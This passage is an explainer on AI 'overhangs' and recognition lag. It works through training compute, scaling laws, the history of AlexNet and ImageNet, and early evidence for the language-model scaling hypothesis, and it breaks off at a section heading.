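# Late recognition of unused AI potential, and whether it causes sudden jumps in capability

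## What an overhang is and how a delay in noticing it is measured

In artificial intelligence, an overhang is a gap between what existing resources could achieve and what anyone has yet built with them. The chips may be on sale and the method in print for years before a developer combines them. Forecasters care about these gaps because the first people to notice a large one could suddenly build something far more capable than any earlier system. Or they could improve on earlier systems faster than usual, but in steps that others can observe.

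Virtual reality offers a simple example. Palmer Luckey founded Oculus, the maker of the Rift headset, and sold it to Facebook in 2014 for $2.3 billion. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why correct technological forecasts so rarely make anyone rich, quotes Luckey's opinion that someone could have built the Rift in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and in mid-2008 for about $500, but "nobody was paying attention". A founder has obvious reasons to tell the story that way, but if Luckey is right, the Rift went unbuilt for several years after the parts and a use for it existed.

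An overhang's slack is its unused resources, which can be chips, money, data or known methods. It is most naturally stated as a multiple of what is in use. If the most expensive language model cost $2 million to train and several companies could each easily spend $200 million, there is a hundredfold slack in money.

Other writers use the word differently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* reserves the term for a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives. Andy Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), emphasised that nobody has realised the ability is there. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) complains that researchers use the phrase to mean several things, and proposes that it should mean that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. When its author asked friends what the phrase meant, the most common answer was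 that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author calls that definition useless, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. The claim that enough hardware exists is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which methods count. When judging a delay, it is sensible to count only methods that researchers had already published.

### Training compute and what it buys

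Slack in AI is very often slack in training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a language model the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. The six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

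Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on the field, lists two Go-playing programs from 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models past 10²³ FLOP. It puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 5,000 times that threshold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude above it. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

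Factors of ten also suit the subject because model quality tends to rise with the logarithm of compute. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. In its simplest form, the error is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power. If the power were −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about 11 per cent, whether from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an approximate power law for ordinary language models, in line with earlier work from 2020 and 2022.

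The error in those formulas is error at predicting the next token, which is not a direct measure of how useful a model is. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), performance on actual tasks follows compute less predictably than prediction error does, and models with similar training compute can differ a good deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Holding release period and developer fixed, they found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. At that rate, a model that scores 50 per cent would score about 69 per cent with ten times the compute, 83 per cent with a hundred times and 91 per cent with a thousand times.

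People could read those figures in opposite ways. Each step requires ten times the resources of the last and adds fewer exam points, which looks like a technology nearing its limit. On the log-odds scale, the same figures lie on a straight line, which looks like steady progress.

Better methods also count, and their effect can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared improvements in method made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods in their data, which ran from late 2022 to early 2025. Compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best models, but only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809 models. A large stock of unused chips is therefore good evidence of what a leading developer could have built, but much weaker evidence for an average developer.

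### Four dates and the lags between them

"It could have been done years earlier" runs together several delays. For any capability there are four dates worth separating:

1. **Feasibility**: some organisation could afford to build it, with hardware on sale and published methods.
2. **Belief**: researchers in a position to try it come to think it would work.
3. **Commitment**: someone with enough money decides to spend it.
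4. **Arrival**: the system exists.

The recognition lag is the time between when a capability becomes feasible and when an institution commits resources to it. Researchers usually come to believe it is feasible somewhere in between. Until then, the delay depends on evidence and scientific opinion, because the decisive experiment hasn't been run or a rival theory is better regarded. The delay after that has more to do with institutions, since the people who believe seldom control the budget, and the people who control it want a reason to expect a return.

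The build-out lag, which follows commitment, is the wait for the computing capacity or the model that the money pays for. This wait is due to construction and electrical equipment, not to a failure to notice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Existing chips don't remove the constraint, because they are in use for other work. Transformer quotes an estimate that a single training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total.

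Only belief and commitment concern recognition. Feasibility depends on prices and published methods, and arrival depends on engineering. A seven-year gap between feasibility and arrival might consist of six years of disbelief and one of building, or the reverse. If building took six of the seven years, the gap would be very little evidence that people had overlooked the potential.

Belief can also come decades before feasibility. Enthusiasts foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, when no display or computer came close to what it needed. Belief has no single date, because different people become convinced at different times. A dozen researchers at a small laboratory can be convinced for years while the board of a large company remains sceptical. The recognition lag depends on when the people able to act become convinced.

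Resources can also lie idle because a government forbids their use or a war diverts them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for rapid catch-up after imposed pauses like these. On a graph, an imposed pause and a failure to notice may look identical, but they end differently. Under a ban, everyone knows about the opportunity and can start on the day the ban lifts. When an opportunity has gone unnoticed, one convinced group can start alone at any time, and the rest find out from its results. Evidence about one kind of delay therefore can't be applied to the other without further argument.

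### Dating feasibility without the benefit of hindsight

The feasibility date is the hardest of the four to determine, because nothing had to happen on that date. The usual method is to estimate how much compute is needed to train the system, multiply it by the price of compute in a given year, and check whether anyone could have paid the total.

Even the price of a training run is open to argument. At the 2020 prices in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $1.2 million on data-centre chips, at the speed commonly assumed for the training of GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of that year). On consumer graphics cards running at full speed, it costs about $29,000. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. No real project would reach the lower figure, since thousands of cards must also exchange data and wait for one another. Still, the two figures differ by a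 factor of 40. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a 40-fold improvement takes about nine years.

A past training run is stronger evidence that a given amount of compute was affordable than an estimate based on prices. DeepMind used more than 10²³ FLOP on Go in 2017, and language models didn't reach that level until two years later. So at least one company could pay for a training run of that size by 2017, but this doesn't show that anyone then had a good enough method for using that much compute on language.

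Methods are where hindsight does the most damage. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a modern chess program. The experimenter ran some 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of the program and against older engines, then matched the results to the speeds of historical computers. Stockfish reached the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov. At its widest, the gap between what the hardware of the day could do with modern software and what it actually did came to two or three orders of magnitude, or a little over ten years. (The experiment held memory constant, which flatters the old machines.)

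This is a hardware overhang, but nobody in 1994 overlooked anything, because Stockfish 8 and much of the know-how inside it didn't exist yet. Under the rule that only published methods count, champion-level chess on a 1994 desktop was not feasible in 1994.

The rule helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the method that eventually worked was usually one of many in print. *Timing Technology* describes the resulting illusion as survivorship bias: people remember the attempt that succeeded and forget the similar ones that failed, so success looks as if it had been easy to achieve. This can shift an estimated date by years. Suppose ten published methods look equally promising, exactly one works, and testing one at full scale costs $10 million. In hindsight the capability seems to have cost $10 million, but a laboratory testing the methods one by one should have expected to spend $55 million.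 With chips improving at 49 per cent a year, a laboratory with a fixed budget of $10 million would have waited more than four years for falling prices to make up the difference, even if it knew one of the ten would work.

Scaling laws weaken this objection somewhat. Where a law holds, a developer can test a method in small runs and estimate the gain from a large one before running it. Estimated feasibility dates later than 2020, by which time such laws had been published for language models, are therefore more trustworthy than earlier ones, at least with respect to prediction error. In all other cases, the estimated date is best treated as the earliest defensible one, and the recognition lag calculated from it as an upper limit.

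### Jumps and ramps

A long recognition lag doesn't tell us what happens when it ends. A jump is a rise in capability worth many years of earlier progress that arrives at once. A ramp is a period of faster but continuous progress, with intermediate steps that observers can see. To tell them apart one needs a unit, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies one, years of progress at the previous rate:

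size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the jump is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more a substantial discontinuity, and one of a hundred years or more a large one. When the earlier trend is exponential, the same calculation is done on logarithms, so a quantity that doubles every two years would have to reach 32 times its trend value to count as ten years ahead.

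The result depends heavily on the trend assumed for earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) credits the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, with a jump of around 400 years in ship size if earlier growth was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years if growth was already accelerating along a hyperbola. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress in one day scores zero, though people who lived through that day might reasonably call it a jump.

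A ramp is a change in slope, and slopes are awkward to measure in AI because test scores follow an S-curve. Scores stay near the bottom while a test is too hard, rise quickly, then flatten near the top, so steady improvement can look like a sudden leap on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fitting scores from many tests together. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty. The expected score depends on the difference between the two and is 50 per cent when they are equal. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

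On that index, the best score jumped and began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, against 135.2 for the best model of the older kind. Older models had been gaining 6 points a year, so the difference is worth about fifteen months of progress at that rate, far less than ten years. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year. At that pace the field gains sixteen months on its old trend every year, and would need seven and a half years to get ten years ahead of it. The climb was also visible as it happened, with thirteen models in turn holding the record among reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds the same combination of a one-off rise and a trend two to three times steeper on three of the four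 measures it examines.

Chess shows why a jump can't be inferred from slack alone. The hardware slack reached two or three orders of magnitude at its widest, yet the rating of the best program on a standard list shows no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Programmers seem to have used up the slack gradually, as they found the methods.

In the recent history of AI, the methods had often already been published, but people lacked the belief or the money to pursue them. That unused potential may also be realized gradually, or it may be realized all at once when somebody finally pays to use it. Which of these happens depends on how much potential had built up by the commitment date and how quickly anyone could turn the money into a working system.

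## Neural networks before AlexNet, from the 1990s to 2012

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. In October 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest, a yearly test of image recognition, with far fewer mistakes than any rival. AlexNet is named after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton.

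Much of AlexNet's design had been published by 1989, so it is a standard example of a capability that came decades later than it could have. The actual delay depends on when the chips, the data and a few newer methods became available.

### What was in place, and when

Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the network's output to find how much each parameter contributed, then changes each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988.

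A convolutional network processes an image with detectors that each cover a small patch. It applies the same detector across the whole image, so it has to learn what an edge looks like only once. Fukushima and Miyake described such a network in 1982. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained one with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. For sequences such as speech, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997 published the LSTM, a network with a memory that stops the training signal from fading over long stretches.

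Graphics chips, developed for video games, also suited neural networks. Researchers ran small neural networks on them from 2004, and a Microsoft group ran convolutional networks on them in 2006. They had to write the arithmetic as drawing operations until 2007, when the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its chips directly. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used a graphics chip to train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day, a job that took an ordinary processor several weeks. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used graphics chips to set a record for recognising handwritten digits in 2010, and in 2011 their networks beat human volunteers at identifying German traffic signs.

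ImageNet, which appeared in 2009, is a collection of over 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories. Online workers labelled the pictures by hand. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the ImageNet contest began in 2010 with a subset of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

### Why most researchers preferred other methods

In 2005 vision researchers had good reason to work on something other than neural networks. Datasets were small, and a network with millions of parameters can overfit, which means it memorises a few thousand pictures without learning anything that carries over to new ones. PASCAL VOC, the main contest in finding objects in pictures before ImageNet, had 20 categories and a training set of 5,717 fully annotated images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the ImageNet contest by its organisers.

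Deep networks were also hard to train. The error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers, so the layers nearest the image learned little. Results depended on the random starting values and on settings that researchers had to find by trial and error.

Meanwhile, the rival methods worked well. A support vector machine draws the boundary between two categories that leaves the widest gap on either side. Its training problem has a single best solution, which standard software can find reliably. Researchers fed these machines hand-designed summaries of images, such as SIFT, which records the directions of edges around selected points. Systems like these won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011.

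Neural networks were also neglected for reasons that had less to do with evidence. The journalist Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that by 2000 most researchers had dismissed neural networks as a dead end. Those who still worked on them often replaced the words "neural network" in their papers with terms less likely to offend. For years, the University of Toronto turned down Hinton's request to hire a second professor in the area. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, a summary of a 2025 public conversation between Hinton and Google's chief scientist, Hinton also recalled offering better speech recognition for free to the company that made the BlackBerry phone, which wasn't interested.

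These are the memories of people who turned out to be right, so survivorship bias applies to them too. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, did support Hinton and an international circle of colleagues, according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*. Still, it is hard to dispute that most of the field neglected neural networks. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, as saying that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. Nobody entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011.

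Hooker's explanation depends much less on prejudice. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of its other merits. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does this badly because all the data has to pass through one narrow channel between processor and memory. Several groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most suited logic programming, and the rest had no consumer market to fund the next version. LISP and Prolog, the usual AI programming languages, were also awkward for neural networks.

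In her most striking comparison, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker calls the years before graphics chips the "lost decades". If her account is right, there was not much to overlook for most of that time, because ordinary researchers had no machine that could train a large network. The hardware lottery explains the last few years before AlexNet less well, because by 2011 some vision researchers had the right chips and were using them for the established method. In that year's ImageNet contest, a team from the universities of Amsterdam and Trento used a graphics chip to train a support vector machine.

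### AlexNet

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. It has 60 million parameters, compared with roughly 10,000 in LeCun's digit reader of 1989. Depth mattered, since the results got worse when the team removed any one of the convolutional layers, even though each holds at most 1 per cent of the parameters.

Two of AlexNet's ingredients were recent. The first was a type of unit that passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, which keeps the error signal from shrinking so much on its way back through the network. Hinton's group had published work on these units in 2010. The second was dropout, which the group introduced in 2012. Dropout randomly switches off half the units in certain layers at each training step, so the network can't rely on memorised combinations.

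Krizhevsky trained the network in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with three gigabytes of memory each. According to TeamDay's account of the conversation, the cards ran in his bedroom at his parents' house.

In the contest each program made five guesses per picture, and its error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's error was 16.4 per cent. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent. The lowest error in 2011 had been 25.8 per cent, so the established methods did not improve in 2012. The figure of 15.3 per cent that many accounts give for AlexNet is for a version that was also trained on additional ImageNet pictures.

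### When the training run became affordable

One picture's passage through AlexNet takes about 0.72 billion multiplications, each with an addition, or 1.44 billion FLOP. Training triples that, as it does for language models. The team showed the network 1.2 million pictures about 90 times over, so the total was

1.44 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Two GTX 580 cards running at full speed for five and a half days could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Krizhevsky's code therefore reached about 31 per cent of their maximum, which is plausible for a careful programmer. If it had reached the same percentage on other gaming cards, pairs of those cards would have compared as follows, at approximate launch prices.

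| Card | Launch year | Peak speed of one, trillion FLOP per second | Price of two | Training time on two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 0.35 | $1,200 | 25 days |
| GeForce GTX 285 | 2009 | 0.71 | $800 | 12 days |
| GeForce GTX 580 | 2010 | 1.58 | $1,000 | 5.5 days |
| GeForce GTX 680 | 2012 | 3.09 | $1,000 | 3 days |

Judging by computing speed alone, a student with $1,200 could have trained AlexNet in under a month in late 2006. The practical date is somewhat later, because CUDA wasn't out yet and the 2006 card had a quarter of the memory of Krizhevsky's, so it would have had to process fewer images at a time. Speed also limits how many ideas a researcher can try. One pair of cards completes about 14 runs a year at 25 days per run, compared with 66 at five and a half days, and a design like AlexNet's takes more than one attempt. Given the experiment by Raina, Madhavan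 and Ng, 2009 is a safe date for adequate hardware, and a year or two earlier is plausible.

Institutions could have afforded the computing power to train AlexNet long before 2012. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that ran at over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. At that speed, the arithmetic needed to train AlexNet would take 13 hours.

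Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) why nobody would use the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s for AI research. He noted that they cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). If an instruction counts as one operation, a machine running at 3 million MIPS would have completed AlexNet's training in under two days. Moravec expected these machines to go on simulating physics, for which there was no cheaper substitute. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote, and he thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

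Some later readers retell this as a forecast that AI would advance only once hardware was cheap enough for a student. Moravec doesn't mention students, but AlexNet fits the retelling well. Its two graphics cards cost about $1,000 and had a peak speed of about 3 million MIPS, as much as a leading supercomputer of 1998.

Moravec's history of the field suggests that the shortage of computing power was itself partly due to what people believed. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. Training AlexNet would have taken 15,000 years at 1 MIPS, and 30 years at the 500 MIPS that a typical program had in 1998. Chess was an exception, because matches against champions were good advertising and computer companies lent their best machines. Moravec attributes the long freeze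 mainly to necessity, but partly to habit and to a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were adequate and that what the field lacked was theory.

### Whether data or methods would still have blocked it

Researchers with a supercomputer in 1998, or a gaming computer in 2006, would have had no suitable training data. No public collection comparable in size and variety to AlexNet's 1.2 million pictures existed before 2009, and even with that many pictures, AlexNet overfitted badly until the team took measures against it.

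However, the dataset was missing partly because researchers saw little reason to spend years labelling images. Pinecone, a database company, says that very few people at the time thought more data would improve their models, and that most researchers dismissed ImageNet as too large and complex. Someone with money who expected more data to help could have started ImageNet earlier, but hardly before the web held millions of photographs and offered a cheap way to hire people to label them.

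A stronger objection is that earlier teams lacked methods such as dropout. Earlier in 2012, Hinton's group tried a similar network on the pictures from the 2010 contest, allowing one guess per picture. It got about 49 per cent wrong without dropout, slightly worse than the best published result of around 46 per cent, and about 42 per cent wrong with it. A team that trained the same network without dropout in 2010 would probably have finished close to the leaders and changed few people's minds.

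If only published methods count, AlexNet as built became feasible in 2012, the year it appeared. A determined team might have found substitutes for dropout, such as averaging several networks, which would move the date back to 2009 or 2010. The recognition lag was therefore at most two or three of the 23 years between LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet. Hinton believed in the approach long before anyone could have shown that it worked at this scale.

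### How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how many years of progress AlexNet was ahead of the earlier trend. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet reduced it by another 9.4 the following year. At the old rate, that reduction would have taken about four years instead of one, so AlexNet was three years ahead. It was four years ahead if one assumes that the error falls by a constant percentage each year, and six if one assumes that the reciprocal of the error rises linearly. All three estimates are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

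This is too little evidence for a firm verdict, because the earlier trend consists of a single year's improvement. The established methods then stalled in 2012, and one could reasonably include that year in the trend. That halves the old rate and puts AlexNet roughly 7, 9 or 12 years ahead, and the 12-year figure would qualify.

The later winners are more informative. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports the winners' scores through 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports those for 2015 and 2017.

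| Year | Winner | Error | Reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

AlexNet's reduction in error doesn't stand out from those that followed, and the winners of 2014 and 2015 each cut the error by a larger proportion. At the earlier rate of 9 per cent a year, the error would have reached its 2017 level in the late 2030s. The field was therefore some 21 years ahead of its old trend by 2017, and no single contest had contributed more than about six of those years. The ten-point margin in 2012 must have felt sudden to the losing teams, but it began several years of faster progress. Observers could also see the programs approaching human performance.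 The better of two people who tried the task had an error of 5.1 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and the winning programs took three more years to pass that.

### The auction, the hiring and the growth of compute

Researchers switched to convolutional networks almost at once. The 2013 ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used them. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task, nine beat AlexNet's score.

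Companies moved even faster. Metz reports that within days after the paper appeared, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu, urged his superiors to recruit Hinton, and that Baidu offered $12 million for a few years' work by Hinton and his two students. Yu had been on the team that won the 2010 contest with the older methods.

Hinton asked whether he could hear other offers first. He founded a company, DNNresearch, with three employees and no products, and in December 2012 he auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London startup. After each bid, they had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which could offer only shares, soon dropped out, and Microsoft gave up at about $22 million. The price reached $44 million, about 44,000 times that of the two graphics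 cards. Baidu and Google were still willing to bid, but Hinton stopped the auction because he preferred to work at Google.

So commitment came about two months after the public proof. The proof was probably more convincing because every team had trained on the same pictures and faced the same hidden test, so a sceptic couldn't attribute the result to a convenient choice of data.

Facebook announced in December 2013 that LeCun would run its new research centre (Braun, 2014), and Google bought DeepMind the next month. By 2015 the large technology companies were spending $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist.

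Google could also offer Hinton computing power. Its research director, Peter Norvig, told MIT Technology Review that the company had tempted Hinton with "models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". To make that offer, Google must have had room to scale up a hundredfold, and the industry scaled up by much more than that in the following years.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training compute figures for 123 notable systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months, or slightly more than quadrupled each year. Growth sped up around 2010 to 2012, but there was no noticeable jump in the amount of compute. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or more than a tenfold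 rise each year. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's small sample of 15 systems and to a separate group of very large models that companies began training in late 2015, though they aren't confident that these models form a separate group.

DeepMind's Go programs of 2017 used more than 10²³ FLOP, some 200,000 times as much as AlexNet. At the pace before 2010, compute would have grown about sevenfold in those five years. Most of the difference came from money that companies like Google already had in 2012, but they took five years to raise their spending to that level.

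Even the researchers who later succeeded with neural networks were slow to see the value of making them larger. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions that Google's Jeff Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on splitting neural-network training across many processors. Dean now calls it a huge mistake that he added processors without making the network larger. The AlexNet team, which included Hinton, wrote in 2012 that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results, but Hinton said in the same conversation that he hadn't fully taken in the lesson that bigger models work better until 2014.

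## Doubt about the scaling hypothesis, 2017 to 2021

By 2017 hardly anyone in AI disputed that a larger neural network with more training data would make fewer mistakes. The scaling hypothesis makes the stronger claim that simple networks become broadly more capable as developers add computation and data, so a program trained only to predict text might also learn to translate, answer questions and do arithmetic. A few researchers at OpenAI believed this by 2019, but most of the field found it implausible.

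Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that error will fall along a predicted curve from the claim that new abilities will appear as it falls. Anyone can check the first claim, but they argue that the second is untestable in its usual form because its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when. Nearly all the evidence published before 2020 was about error, though most of the doubt was about ability.

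### Baidu's curves

Baidu, which lost the bidding for Hinton in 2012, produced the first broad evidence on scaling. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues wanted to predict how much a larger dataset would improve accuracy. They tested six network designs from translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification. They divided each training set into samples that doubled in size, over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. For each sample, they searched for the model size that worked best and measured its error on held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

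In all four areas, once the samples were large enough to learn from, the error followed a simple scaling law, with data in place of compute:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data and α is a constant that depends on the task and the design. The measured values of the exponent β imply very different returns.

| Task | β | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
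|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

Better designs lowered the whole line without changing its slope. A new architecture therefore cut error by a fixed percentage, while more data kept reducing error for as long as the trend held.

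Word prediction (first row), the task on which GPT-3 was later built, had the worst returns of the five, even though the results as a whole sound like an argument for scale. Theory had led the team to expect a β of −0.5 or −1, and they noted that language models would need far more data to improve much. A sensible reader in 2017 might well have expected scale to help more with speech and images than with language.

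### GPT-2 and "The Bitter Lesson"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It was a transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017 in which each token draws directly on the tokens before it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, only to predict the next token. To get a summary, the team put "TL;DR" after an article and let the model continue the text.

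The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. But people were impressed that a text predictor could attempt summaries, translations and answers at all, and that larger versions generally did better than smaller ones.

A month later Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay that gave supporters of scaling a historical argument and a slogan. He argued that over 70 years, general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In his account, researchers keep making the mistake of building in expert knowledge because the available computing power hardly changes within one project, which makes adding knowledge the obvious way to improve. Over a slightly longer period,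 computing gets much cheaper and the added knowledge gets in the way.

This is a plausible cause of recognition lag because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish. Each project makes the right choice for the time it has. But it was weak evidence about language models, since Sutton chose his four fields after the results were in, gave no rate of improvement, and didn't mention GPT-2. Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that much of the ingenuity had come from people, who had, for instance, designed convolution into vision networks, and that a fair comparison would count all the resources a solution requires.

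### A formula for language models

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss therefore means that the model predicts the text better.

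They fitted three formulas, each for a case in which one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for parameters

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for tokens of training text

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute, spent in the best way

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

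The compute formula can be tried on GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a hundred times the compute of the runs behind the formula. It gives

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76

The curve OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73. The datasets differ somewhat, so the agreement slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy, but the forecast was good.

The formula was less persuasive as an argument for spending money. An exponent of 0.050 means that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the curve to flatten soon. They calculated that their trends would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, because the efficient recipe used too little data to sustain the predicted gains. GPT-3 used about a third of that amount of compute. One commenter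 on *Are we in an AI overhang?* therefore asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 was already close to the limit.

### How much ability a small fall in loss buys

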